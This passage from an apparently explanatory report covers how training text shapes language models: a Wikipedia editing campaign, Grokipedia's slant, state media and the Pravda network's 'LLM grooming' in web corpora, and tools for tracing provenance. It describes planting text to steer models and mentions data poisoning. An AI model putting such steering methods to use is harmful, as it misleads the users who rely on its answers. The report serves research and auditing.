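Training on the campaign's sections lowered perplexity on welfare text by 29% compared with the original model. The 32% in the abstract compares the two trained models with each other. The abstract also calls the welfare text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of text they had trained on. A model should predict any text better after training on it.

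### Learning words or learning a position

None of these tests measured what a chatbot says about animal welfare. The example questions include search phrases such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs" and have no answers, so MAGIC apparently measured how well the model predicts the wording of a question. A model could improve at this without its answers becoming more favourable to cage-free eggs.

Brazilek raised a similar objection in a follow-up. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, point out that perplexity mixes up recognising the vocabulary of a subject with taking a position on it. They wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature of language, such as whether a statement was hedged. They fine-tuned models on 100 passages at a time and then tested them on 50 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer took the side of animal welfare.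 The other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, using nearly the same vocabulary about animals. The measure was

preference = average log probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 already preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. The table gives its average preference after training on different passages:

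| Training passages | Preference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.774 |
| With moral vocabulary | 0.891 |
| Without hedges | 0.805 |
| With hedges | 0.663 |
| Claims presented as certain | 0.688 |
| Claims presented as preliminary | 0.496 |

Several kinds of passages about animal welfare made the model less likely to favour animal welfare. A model that gets better at predicting the campaign's text has therefore not necessarily moved towards the campaign's position. MAGIC's results on these closely matched passages were also unstable, and the largest effects changed direction between versions of the dataset.

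Language models often remove hedges when they rewrite text. In the hedging experiment, training on hedged passages produced a weaker preference than training on assertive ones, both in Llama and in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. If this also happens in pretraining, removing "may" and "possibly" could strengthen the position that a model absorbs. The experiment tested opinions about animals, though, so the result may not apply to disputed facts.

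### From 236 documents to trillions of tokens

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the campaign has already shaped models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but they did not test those models. Their argument rests on an estimate of how much a larger body of training text would dilute the edits. They compare a run of 15 trillion tokens with one of 1 trillion, and assume that developers give Wikipedia three times the normal weight and train on it for three epochs:

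dilution = 15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

By this reasoning, the edits would keep more than half of their measured influence. But the researchers measured that influence after fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them from the campaign, not after a trillion-token pretraining run. If each of the 118 campaign sections has 400 tokens, nine passes over them would supply about one in every 35 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token run. Influence need not fall in proportion to that share, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to fall by a factor of only 1.7.

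The calculation may also count repetition twice, since a higher weight usually produces the extra epochs. Also, not all developers repeat Wikipedia, as Olmo 3's mixture shows.

Another part of the argument is that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by containing the same facts. This makes a model more likely to have learned about a supermarket's broken promise on eggs, but makes Wikipedia less likely to be the reason. If many other pages report the promise, removing the Wikipedia section might change very little.

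The study also did not compare Wikipedia with other places to publish. The researchers gave the sections directly to the models, so the results would have been the same if the text had come from a blog. In real pretraining, Wikipedia probably offers an advantage, because developers often download it separately and other sites republish its articles. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to publish similar claims on Wikipedia and elsewhere, then compare models trained on the resulting text.

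The campaign made its edits openly, but research on data poisoning has found that small amounts of text planted before developers collect a dataset can also steer a model.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles by its language model, Grok. xAI's stated aim was to "purge out the propaganda", according to *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025). Musk said that Grok examines a source, such as a Wikipedia page, and works out what is true, partly true, false or missing, as Fortune (2025) reported.

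Grokipedia has since grown to about 5.9 million pages, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Readers cannot edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. In the first few months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes.

Decisions on suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months and 13,002 suggestions still pending. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and none of the articles had changed. The SpaceX article, for example, did not mention the company's stock market launch in June. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September.

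Much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded almost all of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and found that 56% carried a notice saying the content was adapted from Wikipedia. To compare the two sites, they split the articles into pieces of 250 tokens and compared numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of words that xAI copied.

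Some Grokipedia articles without the notice copy Wikipedia word for word. One about an Indian power station repeats the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only about one in 100,000 Grokipedia citations pointed to Wikipedia or a related site. Training data that includes both encyclopedias could therefore contain one volunteer's claim twice, apparently from separate sources.

Deduplication would remove some close copies, but where it keeps the newest version, as in Olmo 3's web text, a slightly altered copy could replace the Wikipedia original. A politically motivated copy may need few changes. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, describes a study of a Russian fork of Wikipedia that differed from the original in only 1.75% of its articles (33,664). Grokipedia's more heavily rewritten articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, so deduplication would more often keep them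 as separate documents.

### Sources, errors and slant

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are reliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors. Triedman and Mantzarlis used the editors' own list of 880 often-discussed websites:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
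| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia has an advantage when its own editors define reliability. Its lead was smaller on a separate set of scores that combined several expert ratings of news sites, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1. Grokipedia's longer articles also have more chances to include a bad source. Grokipedia's sourcing was not worse in every respect, since 19 of its 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this research independently.

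Site ratings do not measure whether articles are accurate. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reviewed some of Grokipedia's additions to Wikipedia's text and found unsupported, misleading or opinionated claims. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. He was unusually well placed to check the details, but one biography cannot give an error rate for millions of pages. He also thinks Grokipedia can find useful details that Wikipedia lacks.

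Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested for political slant by comparing how the two sites describe 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely it was that the author supported conservatives, and how likely that the author supported liberals. The researchers calculated

lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

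In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the share was 53%, and their average lean barely changed. One explanation would be that Grokipedia favours Republicans, but the difference also depends on each politician's views. For members of Congress with a score based on their votes, where liberals have negative scores and conservatives positive ones, the average shift in November was

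shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician with a score of 0.5 would have a biography that leaned 0.18 further right on Grokipedia, and one with a score of −0.5 would have a biography that leaned 0.05 further left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about politicians the way their supporters would. They found no extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on.

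The classifier cannot reliably distinguish describing a politician's views from supporting them, so some of the shift may come from longer or clearer descriptions. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers compared only the articles closest in length. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as its baseline, which isn't necessarily neutral. An earlier study described in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found mainly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

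A quality classifier would probably score many Grokipedia pages highly despite these problems, because they are long, organised and written as encyclopedia articles.

### Cited by chatbots, but used in training?

Chatbots have cited Grokipedia in answers that draw on a live web search. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which the model cited it for claims about Iran and about a historian who testified in a case involving Holocaust denial. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports that the search-marketing company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%. DiResta and Robertson cite a later Ahrefs count of about 356,000 Grokipedia citations across several AI systems, compared with 25 million for Wikipedia.

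These citations do not show that a model trained on Grokipedia. A chatbot with a search tool can cite a page that went online after its training ended, and it can stop citing a site as soon as the search results change. Stan Ventures (2026), another search-marketing company, reported that Google's AI summaries dropped Grokipedia at almost the same time that its pages fell in Google's rankings, in February and March 2026. If a model had learned Grokipedia's claims in pretraining, a lower search ranking would not remove them.

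Evidence of use in pretraining is much weaker. No public record appears to show that a developer has pretrained a commercial model on Grokipedia. The closest evidence is a plan Musk announced before the site existed, to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. The plan makes it plausible that xAI trains on Grokipedia, but does not show that it has.

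Other developers could easily obtain the text, because Triedman and Mantzarlis published their copy of the site as a dataset, and web crawlers may collect pages too. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on 52,304 political articles from Grokipedia, and separate copies of the same models on the matching Wikipedia articles. A comparison like this can isolate the effect of the text, but it does not show that any developer includes Grokipedia in pretraining. DiResta also treated whether any developer does so as an open question in a conversation that Lawfare published the day after her report.

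### Machine-written text inside Wikipedia

Text from language models also enters Wikipedia, where it gets whatever weight developers give the encyclopedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* reports that language models have had an impact of roughly 1% on articles in certain categories, which does not mean that they wrote 1% of all articles. Software for detecting machine-written text makes many mistakes, so some researchers instead look for changes in how often particular words appear across a large collection. This method can show a trend, but not which articles a model wrote or whether they are accurate.

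DiResta and Robertson write that Wikipedia "blocks AI submissions", but Adair describes its editors as still debating how and when to use AI. A rule against machine-written text is hard to enforce because a volunteer can paste such text in under their own name. Zhou, Cho and Terveen found in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) that reactions to edits made with a language model varied with editors' level of expertise.

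The 1% estimate is a poor guide to editions in small languages, which have fewer volunteers to correct a bad translation or an invented reference. A few determined people can also have much more control over these editions. Brazilek and colleagues cite research on how a small group captured the governance of Wikipedia editions in the Serbo-Croatian languages.

Errors in a small edition could also affect a model more, because Wikipedia may supply a large share of the available training text in a language with few other web pages, as it does in the Common Pile. A model that learns faulty grammar or false facts from such an edition could then produce more errors, which volunteers could add to the edition.

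## State-aligned news in training data

Governments that own or direct news outlets publish a large amount of text in the style of professional journalism, often without a paywall, and web crawlers collect it. These governments can influence what models learn without intending to, just by publishing for their usual readers.

### How filters treat state news

There appears to be no direct test of how quality classifiers score state news, so the evidence comes from news in general.

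Filters that use Wikipedia as their standard tend to favour journalism. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that ranks Common Crawl pages by how well a Wikipedia-trained model predicts them, and reports that journalism and other well-written text landed in the best-scoring third. Gururangan and colleagues found that their copy of GPT-3's filter scored ordinary news reports above high-school newspapers, which makes sense because its reference set included professional journalism. The filter also gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to an unreliable site's article accusing the global elite of wanting to cull the population.

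Newer classifiers are less favourable to news, and both FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's reduce its share of the text. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's selection favours reference and science sites such as Britannica and phys.org over general news sites, while DCLM's favours question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* found that FineWeb-Edu's scores also depend on a page's subject, so state news could score higher or lower than the average news article.

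State news gets through some filters. *CulturaX* (2023) describes a multilingual web collection that excludes pages Wikipedia-trained models predict poorly, and FineWeb's developers used rule-based filters. Researchers have found millions of pages containing state news in each collection, but neither collection shows how much of it would get through a newer classifier.

### Scripted news in Chinese web text

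Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, traced the influence of state news from training text to chatbot answers in six studies. The first five concern China, and they use two sources of what the researchers call state-coordinated media:

- 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Both party newspapers and commercial ones printed them.
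- 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader, and shows users approved content.

The first study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which holds 189 million pages. The researchers compared runs of five words. If no run repeats within a document, their measure is

similarity = runs in common / √(runs in the page × runs in the article)

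A page and an article counted as a match if they scored 0.2 or above, so if each had 500 runs, they would need at least 100 in common. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of these pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

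Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it whole, so deduplication could easily miss them. Blocking every known state outlet would also leave most of these pages in the data.

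Waight and colleagues found about 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, which make up 0.04% of the collection. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts state media text copied anywhere on the web, but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, 0.13% of pages matched, which reduces the ratio to about 12. Developers also often add Wikipedia from a separate download, so the ratio in the final training mixture could be even lower.

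The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on such text. The researchers chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one, allowing for small differences. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

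The researchers chose phrases because they recur often, so these percentages do not estimate how much state media the models memorised. A model could also have learned a phrase from a company's website or a foreign newspaper that quoted it. The result is good evidence that the wording was in the training data, but weaker evidence about which sites it came from.

### A training experiment

Text can be in a model's training data without changing its answers. In the third study, Waight and colleagues therefore continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

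- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without the state-coordinated text

The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese training. If the extra training had no effect, about half the answers would be more favourable. With only 6,400 scripted articles in the extra training, nearly 80% of the answers in Chinese were more favourable.

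The researchers give the question "Is China an autocracy?" as an example. The original model and the copy trained on general web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable overall, so part of the 80% probably comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar events. Because the researchers controlled which documents each copy received, the results are causal evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers. The effect also spread to other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese.

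The conditions favoured a large effect. The extra training consisted entirely of scripted news, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese pages in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, where text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The researchers replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

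### The same question in two languages

Models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media influences commercial models, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction by asking the same questions in both languages.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, and did not tell the assistants which had originally been in Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

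The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the judges chose the Chinese answer 53.5% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country.

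The fifth study used questions from real users instead of the researchers' own. It took 822 messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more likely to be more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or somewhat less so.

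Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available when the article came out.

### Other explanations for the language gap

The country comparison is correlational, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways besides the news they publish. The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so those languages do not simply make every government sound better. The pattern also held when they replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

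Other differences between languages are harder to rule out. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English, even without instructions from the state. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, which could make models more favourable even if developers deleted every state article. By contrast, competition between independent outlets can encourage negative news, which may explain why models gave less favourable answers in some national languages than in English.

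Later stages of training could matter as well. If a company uses mainly English examples to teach its model to discuss politics, the model might give more critical or more balanced answers in English, whatever the pretraining data contained. One of the study's comparisons suggests that developers' choices can have a large effect. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions. Language cannot explain this gap, because both models answered in Chinese.

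Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all. Together, the studies make it likely that state news has some influence on commercial models. They do not show how much of the difference between languages comes from state news, because only the Llama experiment changed the training data.

### State media in 136 countries

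In languages with little web text, a few state outlets can supply much of a model's training text. Li, Haider and colleagues measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) with WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, for the web addresses of outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of each outlet. Counting each address once leaves 58 million articles, but the larger figure includes repeated captures because they would also be in the training data of a model trained on FineWeb and FineWeb2.

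State media here includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the table separates out the controlled outlets:

| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
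| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Controlled outlets supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2. The other state-media pages in Uyghur come from unrated outlets, not independent ones. FineWeb2 has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so one active news site could make up a large part of them.

The "controlled" label does not identify which government's views a model would learn. It applies to Voice of America, for example, because in 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US agency that runs it.

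The figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX, partly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also found passages that other sites had copied.

In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, after reaching almost 0.4% in early 2017. Much of the recent change came from independent outlets, whose pages fell several-fold in late 2024 as publishers blocked crawlers. When publishers opt out of AI training, government-controlled outlets may therefore make up a larger share of the news that remains.

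A small share of the web can still be a large share of the text on one subject. Li and colleagues compared articles from controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets, and found 215,984 in English from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The outlets also described the same events differently. Crimea "rejoined Russia" in one Russian article, while Russia "annexed" it in a Ukrainian one. A model would also learn about Crimea from many other sources, which this comparison did not count.

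### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network seems to have few human readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of its sites.

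In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims.

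The NewsGuard statement quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", which normally means pages that a chatbot finds by searching while it answers. But reports of this test often blame training data, as Meduza's headline does.

A later study found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references mainly to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. On such subjects, a search may find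 little except the network's pages.

The two tests used different questions, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network had spread, and reliable outlets may have ignored some of them. The later study used only 13 prompts, which cannot represent everything people ask about Russia or Ukraine. Its results are evidence against a widespread effect on chatbots, but they do not establish what the network's operators intend. An operator could exploit data voids on purpose by inventing stories that nobody else has covered. A NewsGuard editor's article in Lawfare describes both accidental exposure through data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

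Neither test separates the effects of live search from those of training, and live search alone can bring state news into an answer. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state media and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia. Agreement fell in eight of 16 setups, rose in two and barely changed in the rest. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in seven of eight setups, as expected when Wikipedia is also the measure of accuracy. A network that publishes the same story on many sites might have even more influence, because models often follow a repeated claim over one from a more official source.

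DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the best evidence about training. Its audit found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, along with pages from the Russian state broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, a major model with public weights reproduced such material almost word for word.

Filtering and deduplication may remove many of these pages before training. The reproduced passages are stronger evidence, because they suggest that at least one model trained on the text. But the model may have learned some of them from another site, since the network republishes other outlets' material. A model that can complete a passage when prompted also won't necessarily repeat the passage's claims when asked an ordinary question.

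## Tracking where training text came from

A web address often does not reveal where a text began, as with the state-coordinated news found on company websites in CulturaX. To trace such text, a developer would need a fuller provenance record, with at least six fields:

- **Page:** the address where the text appeared
- **Publisher:** the person or organisation that first published it
- **Controller:** whoever owns or directs the publisher
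- **Date:** when the text came out, as well as when a crawler captured it
- **Licence:** the terms on which others may use it
- **Machine rewrites:** each model that rewrote the text, and the version it started from

### How one article loses its record

Suppose the Harwick Gazette, a fictional local newspaper owned by a mining company, publishes an article on 3 May 2019 about a river near the company's mine. A news aggregator copies the article in 2022, and a crawler captures both pages. A developer then extracts the text, removes duplicates and has a language model rewrite what remains.

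| Field | Original page | After processing | Where the information disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | The Gazette's address | The aggregator's address, or none | Deduplication, then rewriting |
| Publisher | Harwick Gazette | The aggregator, or none | Deduplication, then rewriting |
| Controller | The mining company | None | The crawler never recorded it |
| Date | 3 May 2019 | A capture date from 2022 or later | Extraction and deduplication |
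| Licence | "All rights reserved" in the footer | None | Extraction |
| Machine rewrites | None | One, by a model the record may not name | Rewriting |

Extraction can remove the copyright notice and date along with the footer. If deduplication keeps the newest copy, the aggregator's address replaces the Gazette's. The rewritten passage may then have no link to either page.

Developers could avoid many of these losses by keeping the addresses of all the copies when they delete duplicates, and by attaching the original page's identifier to each rewritten passage. This would preserve the Gazette's address but not show who owns the Gazette. Finding the owner requires an outside database, like the one behind WorldStateMedia's ratings of state outlets.

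Licences can be just as hard to establish. On Techdirt's *ai training* page, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues against a California bill that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they train on. He points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works, and that copyright information on the open web is often incomplete or impossible to verify.

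### Records that developers keep

Many open web collections keep the address of each page, but older collections and posttraining datasets often do not. Researchers used these addresses to find state media in FineWeb. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, audits the origins and licences of datasets.

The developers of LLM-jp-4 track what they may do with each dataset. Liu and colleagues give every part of their collection one of five release levels:

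| Level | Train internal models | Train public models | Show in search results | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| L3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LX | Yes | No | No | No |
| LZ | No | No | No | No |

They train their public models only on data from levels L1 to L3. They also check each dataset's papers, documentation and code to see which language models were used to build it. They reject a dataset, even one with a permissive licence, if they find that its makers used OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama. The terms of those models either restrict what developers can do with the output or leave unclear what is allowed.

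This rule excluded FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier was trained on Llama 3's ratings. Liu and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B, which has an open-source licence, rate the same pages (about 450,000) with the same instructions, and trained a new classifier on those ratings. Running it on all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents took 128 graphics processors about a day and a half.

This is a rare case of a provenance check changing what a model trained on. But the check relies on what dataset makers disclose, so a dataset whose makers never mentioned using GPT would pass. The levels are also based on permission rather than reliability, so a page of false claims with an open licence could be L1 while an accurate textbook could be LZ.

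### Matching answers to training text

Other tools start from a model's answer and work backwards. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the full training data of three open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or line.
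2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, that is 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

To choose distinctive stretches, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens:

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

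Stretches of text with lower scores rank higher. A stretch of five common tokens that each make up 1% of the training data scores 10⁻¹⁰, and a stretch of three rare tokens that each make up 0.001% scores 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter stretch ranks higher.

The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. The number of comparisons needed to find a phrase grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so searching a single sorted list of 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 42 comparisons. In a test on 98 conversations, finding matching stretches of text and retrieving the documents that contain them took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

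OLMoTrace matched a model's statement that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair" to training documents containing the same words. A user could open one and follow its address to the original web page. Not every result is this useful. When GPT-4o rated the results' relevance from 0 to 3, the top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, against a rival method on code with renamed variables and other items. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents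 share.

Paraphrasing would probably do the same to prose. If a developer trained a model on a rewritten version of the Gazette's article, OLMoTrace could match an answer to the rewritten passage, but it could trace the passage back to the newspaper only if the developer had kept a link to the original article.

A match between a model's answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages. TrackStar and MAGIC try to estimate influence directly, but they need far more computing power per document than matching does.

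A model can reproduce a passage that was never in its training data in that exact form. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took 1,000 passages that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could complete word for word. They removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Many of the passages the original model had memorised were software licences and other standard text, so near-copies with a different date or name probably remained.

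News articles are less repetitive than software licences, so the rate for them could be much lower. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that use a commercial model's completions to infer which pages it trained on.

### Marks that remain detectable after training

A developer can mark some of the data before training and later test whether the model has learned the mark, instead of searching for matches after training. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried this in the same training run, which combined ten experiments to save computing power.

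Their mark does not change any words. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The researchers added small random numbers to the embeddings of about 0.1% of the training data and saved a copy of this noise. To test for the mark, they calculated

x = (g · w) / (σ‖g‖)

Here w is the saved noise and σ is its typical size, set at 0.075. The gradient g describes how the model's loss on the text changes as the unmarked embeddings change, and ‖g‖ is its length. If the model never trained on the marked text, x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If training left a trace, the average is higher.

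A test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts has to set its threshold at x = 2.33. The formula then gives the share of marked texts that it would detect:

| Average x for marked texts | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |

In the experiment, the test consistently detected more marked texts than the 1% expected by chance. Marks from late in training were easier to detect, which suggests that the final model retains more of what it trained on last.

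A test of a whole archive can be much more reliable than a test of one article, because weak marks can add up. Suppose 100 marked articles each have an average x of only 0.5. If the results are independent, adding them and dividing by 10 (the square root of 100) gives an average of 5, far above the threshold.

A newspaper could not use this method without the developer's help, because only the developer can add noise to embeddings during training. The test also requires access to the model's gradients, which companies do not normally give to outsiders. The method is better suited to audits by the developer, or by an inspector with the developer's cooperation.

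A publisher could instead place a canary, an unusual string of characters, in its text. In the same study, canaries made of rare tokens were easier to detect than those made of random tokens or model-generated text. For texts that appeared only once, embedding noise worked better than a canary with one rare token. A standard test based on the model's loss found no signal for unmarked texts that appeared once.

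The researchers put the canaries directly into the training data, so the canaries did not have to survive extraction, filtering or rewriting. A rewriting model would probably delete a string of meaningless characters from a real web page, and quality classifiers might also give the page a lower score.

### An audit of political content

Open training data lets outsiders check what a model learned from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, a study they have since revised, took large samples from the training data of three model families. They left out code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

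| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
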